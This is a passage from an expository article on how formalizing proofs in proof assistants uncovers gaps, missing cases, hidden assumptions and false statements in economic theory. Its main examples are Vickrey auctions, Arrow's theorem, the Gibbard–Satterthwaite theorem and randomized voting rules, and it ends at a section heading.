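# Hidden assumptions and errors found by formalizing proofs in economics and decision theory

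## What it means to formalize a proof, and what kinds of fault it finds

Formalizing a proof means rewriting it, along with its definitions and the statement it proves, in a language exact enough for a computer program to check every step. These programs are called proof assistants, and four widely used ones are Isabelle, Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Mizar. Chip designers and mathematicians were the first to use the method. In the late 2000s, computer scientists began to apply it to economic theory and decision theory, which use proofs to study how individuals and groups choose, how markets and auctions divide up goods, and how players act in games. They started with Arrow's theorem, a result on the limits of voting rules. The work has since grown, and *EconCSLib* (Bei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents a single Lean library with more than 1,300 theorems and lemmas on voting, auctions, matching,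 games and the mathematics behind them.

The main purpose of formalizing a proof is to make sure that the theorem holds, but doing so also exposes faults in the published version. Some are trivial, such as a skipped line of algebra. Others are unstated conditions, and occasionally a published result turns out to be wrong.

### How a proof assistant works

A proof in a journal leaves some steps for the reader to fill in. Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2018), in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning*, define a formal proof as one that applies a fixed set of rules to its premises, without appealing to intuition or leaving steps to the reader. A typical rule is to infer "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

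To formalize a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, the user first defines a number n as even when there is a whole number k with n = 2k. The user then states that for all whole numbers m and n, if m and n are even, then m + n is even. The proof starts with the program displaying this statement as a goal, which the user breaks into smaller goals. Since m and n are even, there are whole numbers a and b with m = 2a and n = 2b. The goal is now to find a whole number k with m + n = 2k, and the user offers k = a + b. That leaves the equation 2a + 2b = 2(a + b), which the program can prove automatically from its library of arithmetic. Real formalizations run to hundreds or thousands of lines, but most of the lines are like these.

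Tactics, the commands that search for proof steps and fill them in, are large programs, and large programs have bugs. Proof assistants therefore concentrate trust in a small core, the kernel. In *50 years of proof assistants* (2025), Lawrence Paulson, the original developer of Isabelle, traces this idea to Edinburgh LCF, a system announced in 1975. Its programming language had a special data type for theorems, and a program could create a value of that type only by applying an inference rule to axioms or to theorems already proved. A faulty tactic could fail or run forever, but it could not produce a theorem that had not been proved. Lecture slides from the ITP School (2023) describe an alternative, in which the prover writes out a complete proof and a simple, separate checker certifies it. Lean combines the two designs. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, it translates everything into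 a minimal language for its kernel and also lets users extract the finished proof so that other programs can check it again.

Kernels can be wrong too. In July 2026 Lean accepted a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about a simple number sequence. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, attributes the error to an incomplete check in the kernel, which a malicious program could exploit to prove any statement. The main independent checker, nanoda, did not share that bug, but the *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* records that the Collatz files also passed a week-old version of nanoda because of an unrelated bug. An honest user would be very unlikely to trigger the Lean bug by accident, because doing so required code that bypasses Lean's ordinary front end, which catches the ill-formed input. A public test site,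 the Lean Kernel Arena's *Round in progress*, now runs rival checkers on the same examples, including some that a correct checker must reject.

For ordinary users, unrealistic models, incorrect axioms and proofs of irrelevant properties are probably a larger danger than soundness bugs in the prover. In a mailing-list thread with Schmalz and Mark on the reliability of provers, Paulson wrote that he had never seen a piece of work spoilt by a soundness bug, but had seen many spoilt by these other faults.

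### Checking the proof and checking the statement

When the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the formal definitions and axioms. Lean cannot determine whether the formal statement is the theorem the economist had in mind, and the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns users not to confuse that question with whether the proof is valid.

Garg (2026), in *EconCSLib* (a separate project from Bei and colleagues' library of the same name), reports that formalization errors are most common in this translation step. A person has to check the formal definitions and theorem statements against the paper, but does not have to read the formal proofs, which can exceed a hundred thousand lines. If a formal statement is correctly proved but differs in meaning from the informal theorem, the translator has made a translation error, and the original author is not at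 fault.

Readers can also find unstated conditions by comparing the two versions side by side. *PaperFormalizer* (2026), a tool for translating research papers into Lean, lists each hypothesis of a Lean theorem next to the paper's corresponding assumption and marks the hypotheses that the paper leaves implicit.

Definitions need the same care. Paulson (2025), in *The concept of definition*, points out that a formal proof that all widgets are stable is not much use if there are no widgets, or if everything is stable. The remedy is to prove basic facts about a new definition before relying on it, for example that one object is a group and another is not.

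### The second-highest bid

In a Vickrey auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, meaning the highest of the other bidders' bids. With bids of 10, 7 and 4, the winner pays 7. If there is only one bidder, the set of other bids is empty and has no maximum, so the rule gives no price.

Human readers miss this case because few people would hold an auction with only one bidder. A formal proof has to address it, because every later step that mentions the price requires that a price exist. When Lange, Caminati and colleagues formalized the auction in *A Qualitative Comparison of the Suitability of Four Theorem Provers* (2013), they had to either require at least two bidders or stipulate that the maximum of the empty set is 0. They note that the standard literature largely overlooks this choice. Kerber and colleagues print an Isabelle version whose theorem includes the explicit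 condition "card N > 1", meaning that the set N of participants has more than one member.

Either repair takes one line, but the resulting theorems differ. Only the theorem with the stipulation covers an auction with a lone bidder, who wins and pays nothing. Stipulations of this kind are common in proof assistants. Paulson gives the example x/0 = 0, which introduces no contradiction and allows (x + y)/z = x/z + y/z to hold without a proof that z is not zero. But readers need to know the convention to interpret division in a formal theorem.

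Having infinitely many bidders can also cause a problem. Lange and colleagues note that the infinite sequence of bids 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, ... has no maximum, so a highest bid is guaranteed only if the set of bidders is finite or if someone assumes that the maximum exists. An economist would call that obvious, but it still has to appear in the formal text.

### Six kinds of fault

The faults that formalization finds vary enormously in importance. Manuel Eberl, who has formalized many proofs in Isabelle, wrote in a mailing-list exchange with Paulson and colleagues that formalizing almost any non-trivial pen-and-paper proof will probably uncover mistakes, gaps or missing cases. Most are easy to fix, and some people deny that they are mistakes. Eberl thinks they usually go unpublished for that reason, so the printed record understates how common small faults are.

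The scale below sorts these faults by what happens to the theorem, because calling them all "errors" would make a mostly sound literature look unreliable. The examples are invented, and all concern whole numbers.

- A *gap* is a true step that the published proof does not justify. Claim: the sum of two even numbers is even. Proof: "2a + 2b is obviously even."
- A *missing case* is a situation that the theorem covers and the published proof does not treat. Claim: n(n + 1) is always even. Proof: "n is even, so the product is even." Odd n never comes up, though the claim holds there too, because n + 1 is then even.
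- A *superfluous assumption* is a condition that the published statement gives and the theorem does not need. Claim: if n is greater than 10, then n(n + 1) is even. The 10 does no work.
- A *hidden assumption* is a condition that the theorem needs and the published statement does not give. Claim: if ab = ac, then b = c. This fails when a = 0, since 0 × 1 = 0 × 2, and holds for every other a.
- A *false statement* is a published theorem with a counterexample as written. Claim: if 4 divides ab, then 4 divides a or 4 divides b. But 4 divides 2 × 6, and it divides neither 2 nor 6.
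- A *faulty definition* fails to pick out what its author meant. Definition: a number is supreme if it is larger than every other number. Claim: every supreme number is even. The proof is flawless, because there are no supreme numbers.

A superfluous assumption is not an error, and removing it makes the theorem stronger. Gaps and missing cases are faults in the proof, but the theorem is still true. Hidden assumptions and false statements are harder to tell apart, because a theorem that lacks a condition it needs is, strictly, false as written. The fault is fairly called a hidden assumption if the author plainly had the condition in mind, or if the intended applications satisfy it anyway. It is a false statement if the counterexample is among the cases the theorem was supposed to cover.

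Classifying a fault takes some judgement, because the category can depend on the repair. The lone bidder counts as a hidden assumption if the repair is to require two bidders, but as a faulty definition if the repair is to give the empty set a maximum. Faulty definitions are also the hardest faults to grade by severity, because some do almost no harm while others leave a theorem that applies to nothing. A kernel will still accept such a theorem, including the one on supreme numbers.

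When the machine rejects a step, a person usually has to work out whether the problem is in the published proof, the statement or the translation into formal language. Kerber and colleagues acknowledge that careful readers catch the same faults without a computer.

### Preferences, utility, profiles and lotteries

Most of the theorems at issue use the same few objects. A preference relation R is an agent's ranking of a set of alternatives, where a R b means "a is at least as good as b". The relation is complete if, for any a and b, either a R b or b R a, and transitive if a R b and b R c together imply a R c. When both a R b and b R a hold, the agent is indifferent, and the ranking has a tie. Only some of the theorems allow ties.

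The Lean definition that Bei and colleagues print lists a third property, reflexivity (a R a for every a). This assumption is redundant but harmless, since completeness already implies it when a and b are the same alternative.

A utility function u assigns a number to each alternative so that u(a) ≥ u(b) exactly when a R b. If there are finitely many alternatives, a utility function always exists, because we can let u(a) be the number of alternatives b for which a R b. If there are infinitely many alternatives, one may not exist.

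A profile lists one preference relation for each individual. Suppose Ann prefers a concert to a film and a film to staying at home, while Ben likes the film and staying at home equally and puts the concert last. Their two rankings form a profile. Three alternatives allow 6 rankings without ties, or 13 if ties are allowed, so two people can form 36 profiles without ties and 169 in all. A proof that relies on an unstated assumption of strict rankings therefore covers only 36 of the 169 profiles. Bei and colleagues define profiles without requiring a finite number of individuals, and add that requirement only to theorems whose proofs need it.

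A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a coin toss between the concert and staying at home. Its expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. Suppose Ann's utilities are 10 for the concert, 6 for the film and 0 for home. The coin toss then has expected utility ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, so if Ann maximizes expected utility, she chooses the film. If the concert's utility were 20 instead, she would rank the three outcomes the same way, but the coin toss would have expected utility 10 and she would choose it over the film. The distances between utilities therefore matter for choices among lotteries, while only their order matters when the outcomes are certain. A theorem about lotteries thus needs assumptions that a theorem about rankings alone does not.

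### The case for and against formalizing economics

The fullest early argument for formalizing economics came from the ForMaRE project at the University of Birmingham, which the computer scientists Manfred Kerber and Christoph Lange and the economist Colin Rowat started in 2012. Economists often postulate new axioms, and in *ForMaRE*, Kerber, Lange and Rowat (2013) argue that people at first have little or no intuition about them, which makes it easy to believe a false theorem or overlook a case. A mistake about whole numbers is easier to notice because people have used arithmetic all their lives, but nobody has that experience with a newly invented condition on voting rules. On this view, published proofs are closer to plans for proofs than to complete proofs.

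The material also looked manageable. Lange, Rowat and Kerber (2013) observe in *The ForMaRE Project* that undergraduates can often follow the concepts of cooperative game theory, the study of what coalitions can achieve, although general theories are elusive. They add that even Nobel laureates have made mistakes in establishing new results. The proofs tend to be short. The economist Eric Maskin's published version of Vickrey's theorem on second-price auctions takes two sentences to state and six to prove. The Isabelle version that Kerber and colleagues later described has 404 lines in six files, but much of it is general groundwork that other auction proofs can reuse. Formal proofs also make it easier to experiment with axioms, because much of the old proof carries over when an axiom changes.

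In their 2018 survey, Kerber and colleagues concede that economics has no proofs as long or as complex as the major ones in modern mathematics. Twelve referees spent five years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, and ended up "99% certain" of it; no economic theorem has put referees in that position. They also write that it isn't clear that economics has had any disastrous cases of mistaken proofs. They suspect that its greater errors come from poor modelling, and from coding and data errors in statistical work. Formalization does little to prevent those errors. If a theorem assumes implausibly rational bidders, checking it by computer doesn't make that assumption more plausible, though it may make the theorem's assumptions easier to find and dispute.

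Yet the same survey mentions a hidden assumption in a leading paper on matching theory, without which many of the paper's results fail. Two economists found it without a proof assistant, although according to the survey a proof assistant would probably have caught it too. Whether this case contradicts the survey's verdict depends on what counts as a disaster. It does not qualify if a disaster requires serious harm outside the journals, but it comes close if it is enough that a line of research builds on theorems that fail as stated.

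Cost used to be a strong reason to doubt that formalizing proofs was worthwhile, because the work required specialists. Garg estimated that formalizing one paper in mid-2026 took about a week's quota on a language-model subscription costing $200 a month. At that price, even a modest number of repairs could justify the effort, provided that someone who understands the paper also reads the formal statements.

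## Arrow's theorem: missing cases in the standard short proofs

Arrow's theorem is about rules that combine several people's rankings into one ranking for the group. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014), it set the agenda for modern social choice theory. It was the first well-known theorem of economics to be formalized several times. Tobias Nipkow proved it in Isabelle in 2002, Peter Gammie did so independently in 2006, and Freek Wiedijk proved it in Mizar in 2007. All three confirmed the theorem, but Nipkow and Wiedijk found that widely used short proofs skip cases.

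### What the theorem states

Nipkow and Wiedijk both worked from Geanakoplos's *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2005) or its 2001 draft. A finite number of individuals each rank a finite set of at least three alternatives, with ties allowed. A social welfare function takes any profile of these rankings and returns a ranking for society, which must also be complete and transitive. The theorem puts two conditions on this function.

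- *Unanimity*: if every individual puts a strictly above b, society does too.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of a against b depends only on how each individual ranks a against b. If nobody changes their mind about those two, society doesn't either, whatever people now think of c.

Arrow's theorem is that any social welfare function meeting both conditions has a dictator, meaning an individual whose strict preferences society always shares.

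With three alternatives, majority voting can fail to produce a ranking. Suppose Ann ranks a concert first, a film second and staying at home third, Ben ranks them film, home, concert, and Cleo ranks them home, concert, film. Two of the three prefer the concert to the film, two prefer the film to home, and two prefer home to the concert. These majority preferences form a cycle, so no ranking matches them. The theorem needs at least three alternatives because with only two, no cycle can arise and majority rule meets both conditions without a dictator.

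### The first proof and its skipped step

Geanakoplos's first proof starts from an "extremal lemma". If every individual puts b at the very top or very bottom of their ranking, society must do so too, even if half the individuals put b at the top and half put it at the bottom.

Suppose society did not. Then it puts some a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some c. Now suppose every individual moves c above a. Because b is at one end of each individual's ranking, they can do this without changing how they rank either one against b. By independence, society still has a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, so by transitivity it has a at least as high as c. But everyone now puts c above a, so by unanimity society must too, which is a contradiction.

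The rest of the proof identifies the dictator. Every individual starts with b at the bottom of their ranking, and they move it to the top one at a time. The lemma implies that b can only jump straight from bottom to top in society's ranking. The individual whose move causes this jump is called the pivot.

Suppose the pivot prefers a to c. Put b between them in her ranking, at the top for voters who moved before her, and at the bottom for voters after her. The votes on a against b now match those just before the jump, when society had b at the bottom, so society puts a above b. The votes on b against c match those just after the jump, so society puts b above c. Society therefore puts a above c, so the pivot dictates every pair that leaves out b. For a pair such as a and b, the same argument with c in place of b shows that some voter dictates that pair. The pivot can change society's ranking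 of a against b, so she must be that voter.

The skipped step is in the lemma. Moving c above a makes sense only if a and c are different alternatives, and the proof doesn't show that they are. If society ties b with another alternative, that alternative is ranked both at least as high as b and at most as high, so it could serve as both a and c. Wiedijk (2009), in *Formalizing Arrow’s theorem*, reports being surprised that Mizar required this case to be handled. Nipkow, in *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, describes the same obstacle in Isabelle and the same solution, which is to choose a third alternative d, different from b and from the one tied with it. If society ranks d at least as high as b, d serves as a; otherwise it serves as c.

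This is only a gap, because the distinct alternatives always exist. Filling it took about 20 lines of Isabelle. Wiedijk does not count it as a real error, and Nipkow reports no errors in the first proof.

The gap is small, but it occurs where the theorem needs its third alternative. With only a and b, the lemma is false, because majority rule ties them whenever the voters split evenly. A Mizar utility called relprem flags any assumption that a step cites without needing it. After running it, Wiedijk could list all three uses of "at least three alternatives" in the proof: the choice of d, a step in the middle where two alternatives would do, and the last step, where the argument switches from b to c.

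### The neutrality lemma and the case missing in 2005

Nipkow first wanted to formalize Geanakoplos's third proof, which looked like the shortest, but found it somewhat puzzling and set it aside. The proof depends on a "neutrality lemma", by which society decides every pair of alternatives in the same way. If every individual strictly ranks a against b in one profile, and ranks x against y the same way in another, then society's ranking of x against y in the second profile matches its ranking of a against b in the first.

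In the main argument, suppose society ranks a above b. In every individual's ranking, place x just above a and y just below b. By unanimity, society ranks x above a and b above y, so by transitivity it ranks x above y. By independence, it also ranks x above y in the second profile. The construction works only if it doesn't change how anyone ranks a against b, which is impossible when x is b or y is a. If x is b, for example, placing x just above a reverses the preference of anyone who prefers a to b.

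Writing c and d for any other alternatives, (x, y) can relate to (a, b) in seven ways:

| Second pair | Does the main argument apply? | Treated in the 2005 proof? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | Not needed (same pair) | Trivial |
| a, c | Yes | Yes |
| c, b | Yes | Yes |
| c, d | Yes | Yes |
| b, a | No | Yes, separately |
| b, c | No | No |
| c, a | No | No |

The 2001 draft covered none of the last three rows. Nipkow pointed this out to Geanakoplos by email in July 2002, adding that the text never made clear that the lemma concerned two profiles. The 2005 journal version mentions both profiles and adds the reversed pair (b, a) as the only remaining case. It misses two others, in which the pairs share a single alternative that comes first in one pair and second in the other. Nipkow needed Isabelle's help and considerable thought to work out what the published case split covered. The paper's second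 case is "x is b *and* y is a", but it should have been "x is b *or* y is a".

To see what is missing, suppose Ann and Ben are the only individuals, the first pair is concert and film, and the second pair is film and home. In the first profile, Ann prefers the concert to the film, Ben prefers the film to the concert, and society sides with Ann. In the second profile, Ann prefers the film to home and Ben prefers home to the film. The lemma implies that society must side with Ann again.

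A single profile can't establish this. If it had both patterns of votes, Ann would rank concert, film, home and Ben would rank home, film, concert. They would disagree about every pair, so unanimity would never apply. Two profiles are enough:

| Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking | What society must do |
|---|---|---|
| concert, film, home | film, home, concert | Concert above film (Ann wins that vote by assumption); film above home (both agree); so concert above home |
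| film, concert, home | home, film, concert | Film above concert (both agree); concert above home (same votes as in the row above); so film above home |

In the second row, Ann prefers the film to home and Ben prefers home to the film, as required. Society ranks the film above home. By independence, it does so in every profile where Ann and Ben have these preferences between the two.

The example replaces one member of the pair at a time, from (concert, film) to (concert, home) and then to (film, home). Geanakoplos does the same for the reversed pair, going from (a, b) to (a, c) to (b, c) to (b, a). Stopping after two replacements gives the missing case (b, c), and going from (a, b) to (c, b) to (c, a) gives the other. The repair therefore needs only one sentence, and Geanakoplos's proof already contains most of the argument. Nipkow instead reverses every individual's ranking, which reduces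 the case to two that are already proved.

The theorem still holds, and the fault counts as a missing case on the scale used here, but the proof relies on that case. Suppose a, b and c are the only alternatives, and the proof has identified the individual whose change of mind about a and b changes society's ranking of them. To show that she also dictates a over c, the proof places b between them in her ranking. It then compares the votes on b against c with the earlier votes on a against b, which is the comparison the published lemma omits.

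### A textbook version and an email exchange

The computer scientist Noam Nisan used the same argument in *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)*, a chapter of the 2007 textbook *Algorithmic Game Theory*. He allows no ties and compresses the neutrality lemma into a few lines. The proof takes two pairs, (a, b) and (c, d), and begins by assuming "without loss of generality", after renaming, that c is not b.

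A phrase like that is legitimate when renaming turns every excluded case into an included one. Here, renaming cannot do this when the second pair is (b, a). In that case c is b, and it remains so under any relabelling, because swapping the two pairs or reversing both still gives a pair and its reverse. The excluded cases with a single shared alternative fail for another reason. Renaming can make c differ from b, but then d is a, and the construction breaks down there.

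Nipkow could not see how the assumption covered the reversed pair and asked Nisan by email. Nisan replied that the reversed pair cannot occur because each voter must rank the two pairs the same way. But the lemma compares two profiles, and Ann can prefer the concert to the film in one and the film to the concert in the other. The reply would be right if both rankings came from the same profile. Nipkow's other complaint about the 2001 draft had been about the same ambiguity. A human reader found this fault, after already working through the lemma with a proof assistant.

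Nisan's proof also has a smaller gap. The chapter defines unanimity only for voters who all submit the same complete ranking, but the proof applies it when voters agree on a single pair. A one-line argument from independence closes the gap. If everyone puts c above a, society must rank the two as it would if everyone submitted the same complete ranking with c above a, and the chapter's definition covers that case.

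### Finitely many alternatives, finitely many individuals

Geanakoplos assumes that there are finitely many alternatives and finitely many individuals. The theorem needs only the second of these.

Nipkow's formalization of the first proof used the finiteness of the set of alternatives because it represented each ranking by a utility function. Moving b to the top meant giving it the highest existing utility plus one, and an infinite set of utilities may have no highest member. For the third proof, Nipkow represented rankings as relations, and the finiteness assumption turned out to be unnecessary. The philosopher Richard Routley had noticed this by hand in 1979. Dropping the assumption added the small task of proving that some ranking places a below b. This is obvious for a finite set but not for an arbitrary one, so Nipkow used the well-ordering theorem, a consequence of the axiom of choice.

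Without finitely many individuals, however, the theorem is false. Number the voters 1, 2, 3 and so on without end, and call every set of voters either "large" or "small" according to these rules:

- The set of all voters is large, and each set with just one voter is small.
- If a set is large, the set of everyone outside it is small, and the other way round.
- Any set that contains a large set is large.
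- The voters common to two large sets form a large set.

Mathematicians call such a classification a non-principal ultrafilter. The axiom of choice guarantees that one exists but does not provide a way to decide, for example, whether the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters are the large half.

Now let society put x at least as high as y exactly when the voters who do so form a large set. Unanimity holds because the set of all voters is large, and independence holds because society's ranking of x and y depends only on how voters rank those two. The ranking is also transitive. If one large set of voters puts x at least as high as y, and another puts y at least as high as z, then the voters in both sets put x at least as high as z, and they too form a large set. Yet nobody is a dictator, because a single voter forms a small set and so loses when everyone else disagrees.

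No such classification is possible with a finite electorate. Whenever a large group of voters is split in two, one of the parts must also be large, so after finitely many splits of the electorate only one voter is left, who is the dictator. Geanakoplos's proofs use finiteness in a similar way. They change the voters' rankings one at a time until all have changed, which never happens if there are infinitely many voters.

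Wiedijk's introduction to the theorem wrongly says that the finiteness condition can be dropped for individuals as well as for alternatives. The Mizar theorem declares both sets finite and is correct, but no proof assistant checked the English text.

### Ties and the formal statement

Wiedijk expected the formal statement to be obvious, but finding the right one took some time, mostly because of ties. An early version defined unanimity as "if everyone ranks a at least as high as b, society does too". The theorem is false under that definition, because a rule that always ties all the alternatives satisfies both unanimity and independence of irrelevant alternatives but has no dictator.

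Suppose society follows Ann's strict preferences and, wherever Ann is indifferent, follows Ben's. This rule satisfies unanimity and independence, and Ann is its dictator, but society's ranking is not always hers because Ben breaks her ties. Wiedijk notes that Geanakoplos's dictator can make society prefer one alternative to another but cannot make it indifferent between them. Nipkow's informal statement of the theorem allows ties but describes a dictatorship as always selecting one individual's preference, which is too strong. The Isabelle version has the correct, weaker conclusion.

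The other possible mistake is to shorten the independence condition to "if the same people strictly prefer a to b in both profiles, society's strict preference for a over b is also the same in both". The real condition applies only when each person ranks a and b the same way in both profiles, including any indifference. For example, a rule might have society prefer a concert to a film when Ann is indifferent and Ben prefers the concert, but prefer the film when Ann prefers the film and Ben still prefers the concert. In both profiles, Ben is the only one who prefers the concert, so the rule violates the shortened condition. It can still satisfy the real one, because Ann's ranking has changed.

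For the first formalization, which allows ties, Nipkow prints the shortened condition. The theorem proved there therefore covers slightly fewer rules than Geanakoplos's. This is a mild translation error, because the proof works equally well with the full condition. Wiedijk considered the shortened condition but chose the full one, reasoning that the shortened one would make the theorem stronger. The choice was right, but the shortened condition actually makes the theorem weaker because it demands more of the rules.

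### Omissions in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

A social choice function picks a single winner from each profile instead of a ranking. A voter can manipulate it if, in some profile, submitting a false ranking produces a winner the voter truly prefers. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that when at least three alternatives can win, the only functions nobody can manipulate are dictatorships, in which one voter's favourite always wins (the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem).

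Nisan derives the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem, and Nipkow formalized the derivation. It starts with a function f that nobody can manipulate and uses it to build a ranking for society. To compare a with b, it moves both to the top of every voter's ranking, keeping their order, and ranks whichever one f picks above the other. The derivation shows that the resulting ranking satisfies Arrow's conditions, so by Arrow's theorem it has a dictator. The last step shows that this person is also a dictator for f.

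Nipkow lists three omissions:

- The derivation uses the claim that if every voter moves a set S of alternatives to the top, f picks a member of S. The claim is false when S is empty, because an empty set has no members to pick. The hidden assumption is that S is not empty, and every use of the claim satisfies it.
- The definition of society's ranking does not require a and b to be different. Comparing a with itself then makes a rank strictly below a. This is a faulty definition, and adding "a ≠ b" repairs it.
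- For the last step, from a dictator over the ranking to a dictator over f, the textbook offers only the word "obvious".

The third omission is the largest. Suppose f picks w, and let a be any other alternative. Moving a and w to the top of every ranking puts no new alternative above w, so w should still win. Society's ranking therefore has w above a, and so does the dictator's, since the two always agree. This holds for every a, so w is the dictator's favourite. The step "w should still win" relies on a lemma called monotonicity, whose proof changes the voters' rankings one at a time and checks that the winner stays the same after each change. Nisan writes out arguments of that kind elsewhere in the derivation, and Nipkow could not find a way to avoid one here. Filling the gap takes a short proof by induction.

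### Faults found by hand: Blau and Routley

The most serious fault in the theorem's history was in Arrow's own first version. The modern theorem requires a social welfare function to handle every possible profile. Arrow's 1951 version required only that individuals could rank some set of three alternatives in any way they liked. In 1957, long before anyone formalized the proof, the mathematician Julian Blau showed that with more than three alternatives this condition is too weak to rule out every non-dictatorial rule.

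The theorem can fail when people cannot rank every alternative freely. Suppose they may rank the concert, the film and staying at home in any order, but each person must rank a fourth option, moving abroad, either first or last. Let society rank the first three as Ann does, and put moving abroad first or last as Ben does. This rule always produces a proper ranking and satisfies unanimity and independence, yet it has no dictator. Ann dictates only the order of the three alternatives that people can rank freely, because Ben decides where moving abroad goes, whereas the theorem's conclusion is that one person dictates the ranking of all four.

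On the scale used here, the 1951 theorem is a false statement because the counterexample is among the cases it was meant to cover. Cato (2013), in *Alternative proofs of Arrow's general possibility theorem*, credits Blau, and then Arrow in the 1963 second edition of his book, with reformulating the axioms. Economists disagreed at first about how much the repair weakened the theorem. Murakami (1961), in *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, accepted the criticism but objected that Blau's revised theorem needed far stronger assumptions and so lost much of its practical significance. Later versions need weaker assumptions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is enough that people can rank *every* three alternatives freely. The example above fails this condition because nobody can rank moving abroad between the concert and the film.

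Routley claimed in 1979 that the original proofs of Arrow's theorem, and the standard textbook proofs after them, were invalid, but did not dispute the theorem itself. Few people noticed Routley's paper, for which Nipkow counted three citations on Google Scholar, compared with more than 5,000 for Arrow's book. Wiedijk suggests that Routley's repaired proof might count as the first fully correct one.

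The formalizations only partly support Routley's charge. Geanakoplos's and Nisan's proofs have missing cases, but they appeared decades later, so they are not evidence about the textbooks of the 1970s. One of those textbooks has since been formalized in a proof assistant.

### Formalizations that met little trouble

The economist Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) was a standard text when Routley wrote. Gammie (2026) describes *Arrow's General Possibility Theorem*, the current edition of the Isabelle project begun two decades earlier, as a fairly literal encoding of some of Sen's proofs. In the overview, Gammie praises the proofs' clarity and mentions no faults. If Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem had been seriously invalid, a literal encoding would have failed. So Routley's verdict was too sweeping for at least this textbook, though Gammie may have filled small gaps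 without comment.

The same project also covers Sen's liberal paradox, a conflict between unanimity and letting each person decide some private matter alone, and May's theorem. According to May's theorem, majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two alternatives that treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds in the right direction when any voter changes their mind. Gammie proves both that majority rule meets these conditions and that no other rule does. Others have since formalized May's theorem in Coq and parts of voting theory in Lean.

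The trouble Gammie does mention came from the software, Isabelle, whose standard function for the size of a set returns 0 when the set is infinite, a convention like the x/0 = 0 described earlier. Anyone who used that function to write "at least three alternatives" would exclude every infinite set without warning. Gammie instead says that a set has at least n members if there is a list of n different members, which works for sets of any size.

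None of these projects was large. Geanakoplos's first proof takes about a page and a half in print, and Nipkow's Isabelle version takes 350 lines, plus about 100 lines of preliminary lemmas. The third proof took 300 lines, and deriving the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's was only about 20% shorter than proving Arrow's theorem. Wiedijk's Mizar file has 1,121 lines and took roughly one working week, including two days lost on a false start. The difference in length is only partly due to Isabelle's better automation, which is the reason Nipkow gives. Just 442 of the Mizar lines state and prove the theorem, and most of the others set up the theory of rankings.

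Roughly the last 146 lines of the file prove a variant in which individuals cannot have ties but society can. Wiedijk already had an informal argument for it. If a rule without a dictator existed in that setting, one could extend it to individuals with ties by first breaking each tie in a fixed order. The argument was correct, but formalizing it took considerably more work than he had expected.

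## Voting by lottery and ranking sets: two published results that failed

The missing cases in the short proofs of Arrow's theorem took a sentence or two to repair. In the mailing-list exchange with Paulson and colleagues, Eberl gave the example of an *Economics Letters* paper about voting rules that use chance. Its proof was much harder to repair, and the eventual solution was to prove a stronger theorem by a much more complicated argument. In a second result, about choosing between options when nobody knows the odds, the published claim itself was false.

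### Random dictatorship and ties

Random dictatorship picks one voter at random, with equal chances, and that voter's favourite wins. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot that isn't picked has no effect and a voter whose ballot is picked wants it to show their real favourite. The rule also treats all voters alike, unlike an ordinary dictatorship. Gibbard proved in 1977 that if rankings have no ties, it is the only rule that treats voters alike, gives nobody a reason to lie, and never elects an alternative when every voter prefers the same other one.

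Random dictatorship doesn't determine a winner when the chosen voter has two favourites. Suppose Ann likes a concert and a film equally and puts staying at home last. Ben ranks them film, concert, home, and Cleo ranks them home, film, concert. If the rule picks Ann, the obvious fix is to toss a coin between the concert and the film. Eberl formalizes this version in *Verifying Randomised Social Choice* and notes that it can be wasteful. In this example, the concert has a one-in-six chance of winning, although Ben and Cleo both prefer the film to it and Ann likes the two equally.

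A better extension, random serial dictatorship, puts all the voters in a random order. The first voter keeps only their favourites, the second only their favourites among what is left, and so on. If Ann goes first, she keeps the concert and the film, and whoever comes next keeps only the film.

| Rule | Concert | Film | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss between favourites | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Random serial dictatorship | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

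### Comparing lotteries when only rankings are known

Ballots show how voters rank the alternatives but not their utilities, so expected utility can rank only some pairs of lotteries. Under *stochastic dominance*, lottery p is at least as good as lottery q for a voter if, for every alternative x, p is at least as likely as q to yield an alternative the voter ranks at least as high as x. This holds exactly when p has at least as much expected utility as q under every utility function that fits the voter's ranking.

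In the example, both rules give Cleo a 1/3 chance of home, her favourite. Her chance of home or the film is 5/6 under the coin-toss rule and 1 under random serial dictatorship, so she prefers the lottery from random serial dictatorship whatever her utilities are. Other pairs of lotteries are incomparable. For example, Ann's earlier choice between the film and a coin toss between the concert and home depended on how highly she valued the concert.

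Two conditions on voting rules follow from this standard:

- *SD-efficiency*: the rule never returns a lottery when some other lottery is at least as good for every voter and better for at least one.
- *SD-strategyproofness*: no voter can get a lottery they prefer by submitting a false ranking. Getting an incomparable lottery does not count as a successful manipulation, so this is a fairly weak requirement.

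Random serial dictatorship is strategyproof but not SD-efficient. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong (2015), in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences*, show this with four voters and four alternatives:

| Voter | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

Alternative c wins only if voter 1 goes first and voter 4 second, and d wins only if voter 2 goes first and voter 3 second. Each has a 1/12 chance of winning. In all other orders a or b wins, which gives each an overall chance of 5/12. All four voters would prefer an even coin toss between a and b. For voters 1 and 2, the change amounts to replacing c with a and d with b, and each voter is indifferent to one replacement and gains from the other. For voters 3 and 4, it amounts to replacing c with b and d with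 a, and each voter gains from both replacements.

### The lifting step that failed

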